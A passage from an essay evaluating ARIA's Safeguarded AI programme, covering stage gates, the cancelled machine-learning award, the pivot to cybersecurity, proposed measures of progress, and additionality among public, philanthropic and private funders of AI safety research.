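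As with Karnofsky's examples of great philanthropy, however, we don't know how many failures there were for each success. Suppose DARPA had started 20 programmes a year for 63 years and six had changed the world. (The 20 and the six are invented.) The success rate would be about 0.5%. At that rate, there would be only a 7% chance that any of the 15 programmes ARIA had approved by March 2026 would change the world. DARPA also shares the credit for many of its successes with other funders and companies, so some might have happened without it.

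Defenders of the model could fairly reply that world-changing success is too strict a standard, since HACMS succeeded without becoming as famous as the internet. This supports funding a programme for its graduated payoff, but it doesn't make the all-or-nothing version of L any more likely to succeed.

### No ministry waiting to buy

DARPA has another advantage that ARIA's founders could not copy. It belongs to the Department of Defense, which buys enormous amounts of technology. Some DARPA programmes go straight to the armed forces, and others go to companies, which later sell the finished product to the military. Dugan still called the move from research to use "a full-contact sport", even though DARPA had such a customer.

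No British ministry has a comparable need for verified AI. The most likely users of Safeguarded AI's tools are software companies and the operators of power and water systems, and each will want evidence that the tools suit its own equipment. HACMS's researchers could at least hope that military buyers would start to require proofs, but Ammann has to find a buyer or a regulator willing to create demand for the tools.

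ARIA is trying to fill the gap with the help of nine outside organisations, its Activation Partners, which help researchers start companies, build prototypes and find investors. It is also recruiting an executive whose whole job will be to get discoveries into use. These measures may work well for a new medical device, which a start-up can sell to hospitals, but they are less promising for the gatekeeper, because a start-up can't sell the world an agreement to use only AI that comes with proofs. This makes the turn to cybersecurity easier to understand, since companies and governments already pay for secure software.

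### What the mandate can justify

Parliament created ARIA knowing that most of the agency's ambitious goals would fail. That is a good answer to the complaint that public money shouldn't go to a project that will probably fail. If Safeguarded AI produces nothing useful, that alone won't show that Dalrymple, Ammann or their chief executives did anything wrong.

ARIA's mandate is not evidence that its staff chose well, because it would apply equally to a foolish long shot. Staff were also not required to choose a long shot. Under section 3, ARIA "may" give particular weight to the benefits of risky research, but the Act also allows it to fund safer work. If staff had thought Programme S would do more good, they could have looked for a version of it that suited the agency.

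ARIA's design may itself make long shots more likely to succeed. Suppose tolerance of failure raised L's chance of success by 97%, the same as the increase in top papers in the Howard Hughes study. With the original estimate of 2%, the chance would rise to 3.9% and L would be worth 394 units, more than S's 270. With the later estimate of 0.8%, L would be worth 158, less than S. Both figures for L are on the high side, because the biologists in the study had more money as well as more freedom, and a well-run research team has little influence over whether rival AI companies accept mandatory proofs.

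## Stage gates, kill criteria and measures of progress

ARIA's tolerance of failure is useful only if its staff still care whether a project is failing. For years, a funder patiently backing a difficult idea looks much like one that has stopped paying attention. The final result of a long shot like Programme L rarely shows which kind of funder was behind it, because the project will probably fail however well the funder manages it.

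A funder's decisions during a project are more revealing, especially if the funder made commitments in advance. A stage gate is a planned point at which a project must qualify for its next round of funding. A kill criterion is a result, named in advance, that ends a project or part of it. An interim measure is something the funder can observe during the work that should help predict the final result.

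Suppose L's funder pays out the £60 million in three yearly instalments, with stage gates at the ends of years one and two. An interim measure could be the size, in substations, of the largest power grid the team has proved anything about. A kill criterion could be that no grid engineer outside the team has managed to describe one town's network in the team's modelling language by the end of year two.

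Stopping early frees money for something better. Publishing the criterion for stopping in advance also lets outsiders judge a funder's reasons for continuing. By the end of year two there will be reasons for patience, since the engineers may have needed more training, or the next version of the language may be nearly ready. Such reasons are sometimes good, but a funder who published the criterion has to explain why it shouldn't apply.

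Gates can also do damage, because people who may lose their funding after a bad start will choose low-risk work, as in Manso's model. A gate for a long shot should therefore test whether the team has learned what it set out to learn, even if the result is bad. If L's team reported that its language could describe substations but not customers' behaviour, it might deserve another year with a narrower aim. It would be a worse sign if the team had spent two years proving elegant theorems that no engineer had tried to use.

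### How often ARPA-E ends a project

ARPA-E, the American energy agency modelled on DARPA, has kept detailed records of how it manages research. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports an analysis of the agency's first six years by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, whose data included 440 completed projects. The average award was $2.3 million, and projects were planned to last from six months to four years. According to the National Academies, the law requires the agency's programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

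Each quarter, the director reviews the team's progress and gives the project a colour. Green means that it is on track. Yellow means that it has missed milestones but can recover, and red that it has missed a critical one and may not. Directors gave green ratings in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The ratings tended to persist:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
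|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project rated red still had about a one in three chance of a better rating three months later. ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project after, say, two red quarters in a row, and the National Academies think this discretion can be useful, since a project might be red only because its lead researcher was ill. If the odds in the table also hold for projects that have been red twice in a row, such a rule would have ended many whose ratings were about to improve.

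But a rating can improve because the director changes the target. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the true share is probably higher, because the database didn't reliably record changes to an existing milestone's target or date. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may then lower, postpone or drop the target. The director may also set a harder one if a team succeeds too easily. This is a sensible way to run a gate that tests learning, but ARPA-E didn't systematically record why each milestone changed, so nobody can tell how many projects recovered because the work went better and how many because the target became easier.

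ARPA-E ended 25 of the 440 projects early, or just under 6%, and all but three of those were rated red when they ended. Across the data, 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. If that share holds for the completed projects, about 170 of them were in serious trouble at some point, and ARPA-E ended at most one in seven. Budgets grew by an average of $0.2 million per project, or about $88 million over 440 projects. That is more than the $57.5 million that 25 average projects would have cost in full.

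Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, describe the directors' powers as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. The directors used these options often, mainly to change timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research results than projects of the same final size. The directors may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but losing money halfway could also have weakened them. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management can make public research more productive if the funder also takes large risks at the start.

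A hits-based funder should copy ARPA-E only in part. If a few successes supply most of the value, expanding a promising project may matter more than cutting a bad one, and ARPA-E's directors were less responsive to good news than to bad. Ending 6% of projects early, as the agency did, would also be a low rate for very long shots. In a hundred projects like L, about 98 would fail, and a funder who ended six early would pay for 92 failures in full. Some of that spending would be unavoidable, because a project can go well technically and fail only at the end, when nobody adopts it.

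Safeguarded AI has changed leadership, but ARPA-E's record on such changes is reassuring. About 70% of ARPA-E projects changed director at least once, and Goldstein and Kearney found no link between such a change and early termination or a bad final rating.

### The gates in Safeguarded AI

In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple gave most parts of Safeguarded AI a small first phase, with larger awards to follow if that phase went well. The table combines that plan with the later calls for proposals.

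| Area | First phase | Next phase | How ARIA would judge the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | One or two projects per researcher | A change of problem whenever it made sense, perhaps every month | Whether others built on it, and subjective review |
| Applications | £5.4 million for ten teams | £8.4 million, with two to four areas going forward | Working products or real pilots by the end of 2027 |
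| Machine learning | £1 million for up to five teams | £18 million for one non-profit | Benchmarks written by the applications teams |
| Core software | One or two firms to collect requirements | A much larger award | Whether the software met those requirements |
| User interface | One or two firms to work out what users need | Not specified | Reviews by users across the programme |

ARIA opened the theory call first and planned to notify applicants in July 2024. The applications call followed, with a deadline that October. Machine learning was third in Dalrymple's plan, but when ARIA opened that competition in April 2025, it was already choosing teams for the software, the interface and the work on social questions. The delay was useful because the £18 million was still uncommitted when Dalrymple changed his mind.

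The gate for machine learning was the most explicit. Each first-phase team would have one or two full-time-equivalent staff and three and a half months to write a full proposal. Dalrymple wanted this phase to reduce the risk of the large award, and warned that ARIA might fund nobody if it was not confident in any of the teams.

Applicants also had to choose a quantitative measure for each of four technical objectives: building world models, reasoning with them, verifying safety and training controllers. They had to establish a baseline for each measure with off-the-shelf tools, then predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for both their own work and general AI progress. This was an excellent requirement, because the answers could have shown how much the £18 million would add.

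In the other areas, the theory teams had to deliver a complete definition of the modelling language in September 2026, and the software teams had to finish implementing it by August or September 2027. ARIA would narrow the applications to between two and four areas in July 2026. The remaining teams would deliver products or pilots by the end of 2027, which would have left them about four months to use the finished software.

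Apart from the July 2026 selection, these were delivery dates with no stated consequence for missing them. If the theory teams had delivered a definition on time but programmers had found it too complicated to implement, the teams would still have met their date, and ARIA would have had no rule for deciding whether to simplify the language, extend the work or stop.

The areas also depended on one another. The machine-learning team would have approved the software's requirements in May 2026 and maintained the code after its completion. When ARIA cancelled that team's award, the tools lost an important user as well as their planned maintainer.

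### How ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

ARIA explained the cancellation in an interview with Dalrymple on 28 November 2025, but he dates the decision to around the 1 October application deadline. He told ARIA that he was responding to a trend across the last four or five frontier models, all of which were more capable than he had expected.

He now expected ordinary AI progress to supply much of what the non-profit was meant to develop, so he saw far less value in a dedicated team. At first he still planned to let the competition run. But when he told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team, the chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?"

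Dalrymple hadn't realised he could abandon the competition so late, but once he knew, he quickly agreed. The three of them then called Gur, the chief executive, who approved at once.

If the competition had continued, reviewers would have worked through the proposals in October and interviewed the best applicants in November. Dalrymple had asked for applications of 30 to 50 pages, with most of the pages about how the new organisation would govern itself. Each applicant also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Stopping early spared reviewers this work and saved applicants from finishing proposals that would probably fail.

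However, many of those applicants had already done most of the work, and teams outside the first phase had done it without ARIA's money. Good teams may be more reluctant to enter the next competition, or may wait until ARIA seems committed. ARIA's own cost was small by comparison. It had set aside £1 million for the first phase, about 6% of the £18 million main award, and this let it move the £18 million when the evidence changed.

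### The May 2026 plan

After the cancellation, ARIA had money to reassign but no finished plan for it. In May 2026, about eight months after the decision, Ammann published a new thesis for the programme. It moved the £18 million into the tools, dropped machine learning as a separate area and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme was still due to finish at the end of 2027.

Dalrymple originally designed the tools mainly for AI that controls physical systems such as power grids, but they now also have to cover software, computer chips, scientific models and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple explained the turn towards software by saying that results arrive faster there and that people will need better ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves.

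ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes the cybersecurity call as a test of the hypothesis that AI-assisted formal methods can make very secure software practical at scale. In the original design, as described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, three to six teams would each get £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and the independent attackers, or "red team", would document their results in every cycle. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay introducing the call, explains that the eight-week cycles let teams keep raising their ambitions as AI improves.

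A team that started in October 2026 would have time for about eight of these cycles before the programme ends. This gives ARIA far more chances to learn and respond than it had under the old schedule. But a cycle works as a stage gate only if a team that keeps failing the red team's tests can lose its remaining money, rather than just being given a new target for the next eight weeks.

ARIA has since kept the call open and reviews applications in quarterly batches. It says it may decline to fund anyone in a given batch, which at least preserves the freedom that proved useful with the £18 million.

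### Did the gate work?

ARIA split a risky award into a cheap first phase and an expensive second one, and warned everyone that the second might not happen. When the director learned something important and changed his mind, the agency let him act on it. Many public funders would have made the award anyway, because the money was in the budget and the competition was nearly over. Later events partly support his forecast. By October 2026, Claude could prove security properties for more than a hundred software libraries. That is good evidence that AI companies would make progress on verification without ARIA's £18 million, but much weaker evidence that they would train a verified controller for a power grid.

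Critics could reply that ARIA never used the stage gate it had set. The published criteria for the award were the team's technical ability, its organisation, its motivation and the benefit to Britain. A team could have met all four and still lost the money, because Dalrymple had stopped believing that the work needed a dedicated team. ARIA's warning that it might fund nobody also referred to a lack of confidence in the applicants.

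ARIA could easily have published a suitable criterion, for example by announcing in June 2025 that it would make no award if it expected off-the-shelf AI to reach 80% of the applicants' target scores by the end of 2027. The applicants' predictions would then have helped ARIA decide. Instead, ARIA abandoned the competition before it could compare those predictions. Waiting would have taken several more weeks, but it would have given other funders a set of forecasts from people who knew the field, which they could later have checked.

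A decision can be right without following a rule, and I don't think any sensible rule written in early 2024 would have anticipated the next eighteen months of AI progress. But informal decisions are hard to learn from. According to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*, the National Academies wanted ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including those it ended. ARIA's interview is a start, but Dalrymple didn't say in it which of the four technical objectives AI companies would achieve, or by when, so nobody can properly score his forecast.

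The new aim is harder to defend than the cancellation. The old plan would have tested whether a verified controller could outperform ordinary ones, which was uncertain and central to guaranteed-safe AI. The new plan starts with secure software, where HACMS had already shown that formal methods work. Ammann answers that HACMS didn't show how to do this cheaply for large systems. That is fair, and success at scale would be valuable. But people would still know little about whether anyone can model and verify the physical world, so a critic could reasonably say that ARIA had moved the aim towards what it could reach.

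ARIA also hasn't applied to its tools the test that Dalrymple set for the machine-learning applicants. If AI progress made a dedicated machine-learning team unnecessary, it might make dedicated proof tools unnecessary too. Ammann argues that existing tools suit human users, whereas AI agents need to work on a proof in parallel, store its parts as structured data and check each change without rechecking everything. This is plausible, but AI systems have already written proofs of many millions of lines without ARIA's toolkit. The natural test is to give the same AI agents the same problems, once with ARIA's tools and once with the best free alternatives. The May 2026 plan doesn't specify any result of such a comparison that would lead ARIA to stop or shrink the work on tools.

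ARIA therefore deserves credit for stopping the award, but rather less for how it protected itself against a mistake in choosing the replacement.

### What to measure before the end of 2027

Ammann wants the applications to progress in both scope and scale. Scope means the kinds of system that people can model and verify. The simplest are programs that do one thing at a time and involve no chance. Harder cases include many processes running at once, unknown probabilities, physical equipment and neural networks. Scale, for her, means closeness to real use. It ranges from toy examples, through single components and whole systems, to software that stays verified while its owners change it and attackers try to break it.

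These are good scales, but Ammann attaches no numbers or dates to them. She says the programme will regularly reconsider what counts as ambitious, because nobody knows how fast AI will improve. That helps keep the teams from settling for easy work, but it also means somebody has to keep a fixed record of the earlier targets, or nobody will be able to tell whether the programme met them. Four measures could provide such a record.

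The size of the largest verified system is easy to count, but it can mislead as a measure of progress when the type of system stays the same. A funder who tracked only the size of verified neural networks would have seen a ten-thousandfold improvement between 2017 and 2022, even though, for AI systems that act in an environment, verification still worked only in simple settings. ARIA should therefore report the largest verified system of each type and exactly what the team proved about it.

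At the invented price of £100,000 per person-year used earlier, the seL4 proof cost £110 per line of code. A cybersecurity team with £3 million could verify about 27,000 lines at that price. If the team proved equally strong properties of 270,000 lines on the same budget, it would have cut the cost per line by a factor of ten. Lines of code are a better unit here than lines of proof, because an AI system can make a proof arbitrarily long.

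The full cost has to include people's work on the specification. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the £110 consists of £100 for the proof and £10 for writing and checking the specification. If AI makes the proof a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to £11, of which £10 is for the specification. Even free proofs would then save only another £1. A team that reported only the cost of the proof would still appear to be making rapid progress after the full cost had almost stopped falling.

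ARIA would also need to separate its own contribution from that of AI companies, because costs will probably fall sharply by 2027 whatever ARIA does. It could do this by comparing the costs of a team using its tools with those of a similar team without them. Another useful figure would be the cost of repairing a proof after an ordinary software update, because a company that updates its software every week can't pay for a new proof each time.

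Errors in specifications matter more as AI takes over the proofs, but the number found is an ambiguous measure of progress. If the red team finds twenty, the specification may be poor or the red team may be very good. If it finds none, it may not have looked hard enough.

Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake that would help here. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. ARIA could have two groups examine the same specification without talking to each other. If one group finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

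20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The groups have found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain. If only three errors appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still to find.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the groups search independently. In practice, both groups will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, so the estimate will usually be too low. A small overlap strongly suggests that many errors remain, but a large overlap could just mean that the groups think alike. ARIA planned for one red team, but it could split that team in two for this purpose at little extra cost.

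People who don't depend on ARIA for money have little reason to use a bad tool, so their choosing the toolkit is good evidence that it is useful. Downloads and free trials at companies whose staff ARIA is paying are poorer evidence, because a programmer can download the toolkit and never open it, and a paid company has another reason to try it. The number of users may also become misleading, since Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users, and one company could inflate the count by running ten thousand agents for an afternoon. A better measure would be the number of organisations that have used the toolkit in their ordinary work for at least six months without a subsidy.

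This measure comes too late to guide most of the programme. If the tools are ready in late 2027, no organisation could have used the finished version for six months before the funding ends. In the meantime, ARIA could watch a few engineers from outside the programme use an early version to model a system they know well, and record where they give up. This test would be cheap and close to the kill criterion proposed for L.

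### Results so far

Few of these numbers exist yet. ARIA's programme page describes how the cybersecurity teams will work but reports no results from the red team's attacks. When Dalrymple gave his 2026 podcast interview, people still had no tool to try. The early applications teams have produced interviews, requirements and draft models. These may be useful, but they don't show that anyone can verify a large physical system.

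At the time of that interview, the theory teams were at least on schedule, since Dalrymple expected their thesis on the modelling language in September 2026, the month ARIA had set for the handover. A thesis delivered on time is encouraging, but the programmers who have to implement it will learn more about its quality than the theory teams can.

ARIA could still set conditions for funding a successor to Safeguarded AI. It might require, for instance, that by September 2027 the toolkit beats free alternatives on an agreed set of problems, and that engineers from at least two unpaid organisations have each modelled a system of their own. If neither happened, ARIA could still fund a successor, but its staff would have to explain publicly why they had changed their minds.

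## Additionality and crowding between public, philanthropic and private money

A successor to Safeguarded AI could meet both of those conditions and still be a poor use of public money if somebody else would have built the same tools anyway. A funder's additionality is the share of a result that would not have happened without that funder. Its money can also displace other funding (crowding out), as when a company cuts its own research budget because the state has offered to pay, or attract more (crowding in), as when it pays for a prototype that persuades an investor.

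With a graduated payoff, Programme L is worth 300 units and Programme S 270. If all of S's result depends on the grant, L falls behind once more than a tenth of its own result would have come without the grant. That margin is thin, because AI companies have recently entered L's field. But companies also have their own reasons to test and monitor their models, so S deserves the same scrutiny. If a third of S's result would have come anyway, S is worth 180, and L matches it if only 60% of L's result depends on the grant.

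The comparison also depends on which part of L somebody else would supply. Of L's 300 units, 200 come from a world with gatekeepers and 100 from tools and verified software. No company is about to deliver the gatekeepers, but several may deliver some of the software. If the gatekeepers depend entirely on L, L stays ahead of a fully additional S as long as at least 70 of the other 100 units also depend on it.

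### Sooner, or at all

Funders often take credit for causing a result that they only brought forward. Suppose that without L, another group would produce exactly the same results three years later. (The numbers here are invented too.)

The software would stay useful for 20 years, until something better replaced it. Having it three years earlier is therefore worth 3/20 of its value, or 15 of the 100 units. The gatekeepers are worth having only if they are in place before somebody deploys a catastrophic AI system. If there is a 10% chance of that each year, the chance that it happens during the three years is

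1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

so the head start is worth 54 of the 200 units. L's total drops from 300 to 69. To match S, it would have to bring everything forward by about 19 years.

A head start is worth more when the danger is close. At 30% a year, the same three years would be worth 146 units. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can therefore reasonably pay a lot for speed, provided L would be ready in time.

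ARIA now says it is paying largely for speed. In its cybersecurity call, it describes the programme as seeking to "accelerate this transition" to software that defenders can secure. ARIA should therefore estimate how many months sooner its funding will bring secure software, and compare the benefit of those months with the cost. If secure software is coming anyway, using its full value would overstate the benefit of the funding.

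### How machine-checked proof became a business

The case for additionality was strong in 2024 because, as Dalrymple pointed out, very little research was going into quantitative guarantees. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy had already launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme for research on machine-learning systems that designers could be highly confident were safe. But nobody was offering anything like £59 million for work on world models, specifications and verifiers together.

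Investors then became interested in one of the ingredients, AI that writes mathematics in a form a computer can check. Harmonic, an American start-up that builds such AI, raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million that November, by its own announcements. That adds up to $295 million, more than three times Safeguarded AI's budget. Axiom, a similar start-up, raised $64 million in its first round in 2025. The large AI companies were also paying for this work, as Claude's proofs about software libraries later showed. ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award partly because Dalrymple told it he expected many of the capabilities to arrive "by default".

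This private money substitutes for ARIA's spending on L's verified software, because ARIA doesn't need to verify a library that Anthropic has already verified. But it complements spending on the gatekeepers. Proofs were only one of L's four steps, and once AI companies supply them, money spent on the other three is more likely to produce gatekeepers. AI-written proofs doubled L's chance of full success to 4%, so the gatekeepers alone would be worth 400 units, more than S, even if companies supplied all of the verified software.

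That argument depends on the original adoption estimate. With the lower estimate, full success is worth only 80 units, and L still ranks below S even after adding all 100 units of software. A funder who has given up on gatekeepers must therefore rely on the part of L where private competition is strongest.

ARIA might also influence what the companies train their models on. Dalrymple told ARIA that the companies were eager for new and difficult training tasks, and that a set of examples such as verifying a firewall could be invaluable to them. If so, a modest public gift could crowd in private money by directing a great deal of the companies' computing power towards problems that matter for safety. But if the companies would otherwise have trained on other proofs, their total spending wouldn't rise, and ARIA would have changed only the choice of examples.

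### What companies leave out

Proofs suit an AI company because a program can check them, so the company can train an AI on millions of attempts and score each one automatically. Nobody can score models in climate science, epidemiology or economics that way, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. Ammann suggests checking these models for consistency rather than correctness, which is useful for science but much less convenient for training an AI.

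Companies such as aircraft makers and grid operators have modeled physical systems for decades. But they have little reason to pay for a common language that connects one company's model of a grid to somebody else's model of an epidemic, or for a model that rivals and regulators can inspect, because the benefits would go mostly to other people.

Even some very common machines lack formal specifications. According to ARIA, a processor's instructions are usually specified only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, and people discover the ambiguities when two manufacturers' chips behave differently. Someone has to write a formal specification before anything can be proved about how the instructions behave.

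Ammann's programme also covers fair ways of choosing the acceptable risk of a blackout, and companies have little reason to fund that research. But a company selling verified software might well pay for the programme's work on how to show a regulator that a proof applies to the system in use without revealing trade secrets, because such a method would help it sell its software.

ARIA's priorities fit these gaps imperfectly. The toolkit is meant to cover physical systems, but the first applications are in cybersecurity, where companies already have customers. The call gives evidence that the market leaves gaps there too. One of its example targets is the software that controls which devices may connect to each other through WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. Tailscale and Cloudflare both sell popular versions of this software, and as of May 2026 neither version had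 a formal proof. The work may have needed public money, or customers may be content without proofs, in which case ARIA may pay for a verified version that few people install.

ARIA sets conditions that a private investor might not. Teams own what they build but must publish their specifications and proofs. If they take no steps towards commercial use or deployment within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require an open licence. So even where a company would have built the same product anyway, the public may get a more open version. In that case ARIA's funding adds only the openness, which has value, but less than the whole product.

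### Who else pays

The American programme set aside $20 million for 2023 and 2024, and the National Science Foundation announced its first $10.9 million of awards in late 2023. The Alignment Project's grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. They average roughly £450,000, so a typical grant would pay for a small research team but not a programme like L.

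LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, started with about $30 million. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024–27 | Guaranteed-safe AI |
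| National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy | $20 million | 2023–24 | Machine-learning systems with high-confidence safety |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Making AI behave as people intend |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million | 2025 | Grants to many organisations |
| LawZero's first donors | About $30 million | 2025 | Scientist AI |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and growth of the field |
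| Harmonic's investors | $295 million | 2024–25 | AI that writes machine-checked mathematics |

Only the first row is devoted to guaranteed-safe AI, though several of the others have supported some of it. The rows also overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in three of them. Tallinn supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money and also gave to LawZero. Schmidt Sciences gave to LawZero too, and both it and ARIA back the Alignment Project. A long list of donors can therefore reflect the views of a few people who talk to one another rather than several independent endorsements.

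Donors also cannot count on this government money continuing. In February 2026 the UK government said that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since said that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. A philanthropist who turned down a good proposal in March because they expected the government to fund it soon would have been mistaken.

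### Does public money displace private money?

Economists have studied crowding out in many industries and have not found a consistent answer. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 33 sets of results and found that public money displaced private research spending in 11 of them. Many of the underlying studies did not account for governments' tendency to fund promising companies, which would have attracted private money anyway. Simply comparing funded and unfunded companies therefore makes the grants look more effective than they are.

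Sabrina Howell found a way around this in *Financing Innovation* (2017), a study of early-stage grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded as many from the top as the budget allowed. Companies just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, apart from the grant, so Howell compared the two groups. She found that a first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased patents and revenue. A second-stage grant of about $1 million had much smaller effects.

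A hundred first-stage grants, costing $15 million in total, would lead to about nine more companies raising venture capital. This is strong evidence that the grants crowd in private money for the winners, but weaker evidence that they do so for the field as a whole, because the investors might otherwise have backed a competitor.

Howell's evidence suggested that the grants worked because companies used the money to build and test prototypes, not because a government award reassured investors that a company was good. If the same holds for AI safety, ARIA missed an opportunity in the first phase of its machine-learning competition, which paid teams to write proposals. That phase offered up to five teams an average of £200,000 each, more than the companies in Howell's study got in the first stage. A team that had built a working prototype could have shown it to investors after ARIA cancelled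 the main award.

Many AI safety groups are charities, which may raise less from private donors after receiving a grant. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, found that each extra dollar of grants to American charities reduced their private donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because the charities put less effort into fundraising once they had the grant. If an AI safety charity behaved like this, a £1 million grant would leave it only about £250,000 better off. The funder could limit the loss by asking the charity to keep looking for other donors, although a charity that needs less money might reasonably prefer to focus on its research.

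ARIA's cybersecurity call will pay all of a project's costs, which lets teams without rich backers take part but also lets a company save money it would have spent. ARIA welcomes contributions from applicants and counts them in a proposal's favour when they make success more likely. A contribution suggests that a company is serious, but it can also mean that the company wanted to do the project anyway, so a funder that rewards contributions may choose the projects that need its money least.

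Applicants must also say whether they have secured or are seeking other money for the same project. Asking what they would do if ARIA refused would be more useful, but every applicant has a reason to say the work would stop. ARIA could instead adapt Howell's method and check, two years later, what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected. With so few teams it couldn't calculate a reliable average, but it could learn a lot from individual cases. It could start with the teams that prepared bids for the cancelled £18 million. If one of them found other money and went on to build a verified controller, ARIA was right that the work didn't need its funding. If they all gave up, and no AI company has done the work either, the cancellation looks more harmful.

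### When the state has already paid

A philanthropist who thinks guaranteed-safe AI is promising may still be right not to fund it, because ARIA may already be funding the best researchers and a new donation would go to the next-best team. A donor who paid for something already in ARIA's budget would do even less for AI safety, because ARIA could spend the savings on another programme, such as brain implants.

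But standing back is risky when every funder does it. Suppose two funders each have £60 million, and each values L at 300 units and S at 270. Each thinks there is an even chance that the other will pay for L. This reduces L's expected marginal impact to 150 units for each funder, so both choose S. L gets nothing, although both funders preferred it, and S gets a second £60 million that probably does less good than the first. Funders could prevent this by telling each other their plans, though too much discussion can also make their judgements less independent.

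ARIA's commitment can also make a small additional grant more valuable. In the invented example, S produces 4.5 units per £1 million, and L has a 20% chance of a partial result worth 500 units. If a further £1 million for documentation and maintenance raised that chance to 22%, it would add 10 units, more than twice as much as the same money spent on S. Without the £60 million already spent, there would be no tool to document or maintain.

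The real programme has several gaps of this kind. Nobody has yet arranged long-term maintenance for the toolkit, and ARIA usually requires most of a project's costs and staff time to be in Britain, which makes it harder for good teams abroad to get funding. New ideas for tools are also hard to fund, because ARIA had committed all its tooling money by May 2026 and the cybersecurity call excludes projects that only build tools. A philanthropist might be the only funder able to support an idea for a better proof checker before 2028. A donor could also pay for a comparison between ARIA's toolkit and the free alternatives, which would be more credible coming from someone other than ARIA.

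These opportunities are small and don't justify matching ARIA pound for pound. They also depend on the toolkit being worth maintaining, since if it were worse than the alternatives, documentation would only help people use an inferior tool.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders disagreed widely about the Topos Institute in 2025. The institute's British sister organisation, Topos Research UK, has a project in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. One recommender could sensibly treat ARIA's support as a reason to give less, and another as a reason to pay for whatever ARIA would not. The published recommendations don't give reasons, so they don't show whether this contributed to the disagreement.

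### Would the mathematicians have worked on AI safety anyway?

Money can be fully additional and still achieve little if it only moves researchers from one safety project to another. Suppose a safety researcher would produce 8 units of good in her present job and 10 on L, so hiring her adds 2. A mathematician who would produce only 4 units on L, but would otherwise do nothing for AI safety, is the better hire because all 4 units are gained. A programme's results can therefore understate the good it does if it recruits from outside the field, and overstate it if it recruits from within.

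By this standard, Safeguarded AI's theory teams look promising. ARIA lists researchers in category theory, probability, programming languages and distributed systems, from universities including Edinburgh, Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn. Few of these subjects had much to do with AI safety before. The list doesn't show what the researchers would have done without ARIA's funding, but their publications offer some clues.

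Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who each lead a project, were already working on closely related problems. In 2021 they and two colleagues published a method for training neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, which are similar to the danger score in the grid example and can be used to prove that a system stays stable. They would probably have continued such work under another grant. ARIA may have done more to change the direction of Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers. Both lead projects on the abstract mathematics of systems, and in April 2026 they published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. A proof about a national grid would need a method like this. Neither case is conclusive, since researchers change topics for many reasons, and mathematicians who study how systems fit together might have come to work on Lyapunov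 functions anyway.

Some researchers may have carried on as before and described their work as AI safety. If so, the funder paid for good mathematics but got little extra safety. ARIA's frequent reviews and its demand for a single joint definition of the modelling language make such relabelling harder, because each team's work has to fit with everyone else's.

Vanessa Kosoy was working on the mathematics of AI alignment well before Safeguarded AI began, and ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute have all supported her research. Additionality is a good guide to one funder's next decision, but a poor way to divide credit among several funders afterwards. Suppose four funders each pay a quarter of a project's costs. If losing any one of them would end the project, each can claim the whole result as additional, and their claims add up to 400%.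 If the project could easily survive the loss of any one, each has an additionality of zero, even though the project would stop if all four left.

Funders also compete for people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that much of the increase in American public research spending went into higher pay, because the number of trained scientists couldn't grow quickly. He calculated that ignoring this could make such spending look 30 to 50% more effective than it was. The supply of people who understand formal methods, security and AI is probably even less flexible. ARIA's cybersecurity teams need all three skills, and the UK AI Security Institute, which has recruited more than 100 technical staff, looks for some of the same people. The companies do too, and Axiom persuaded the number theorist Ken Ono to leave his university post.

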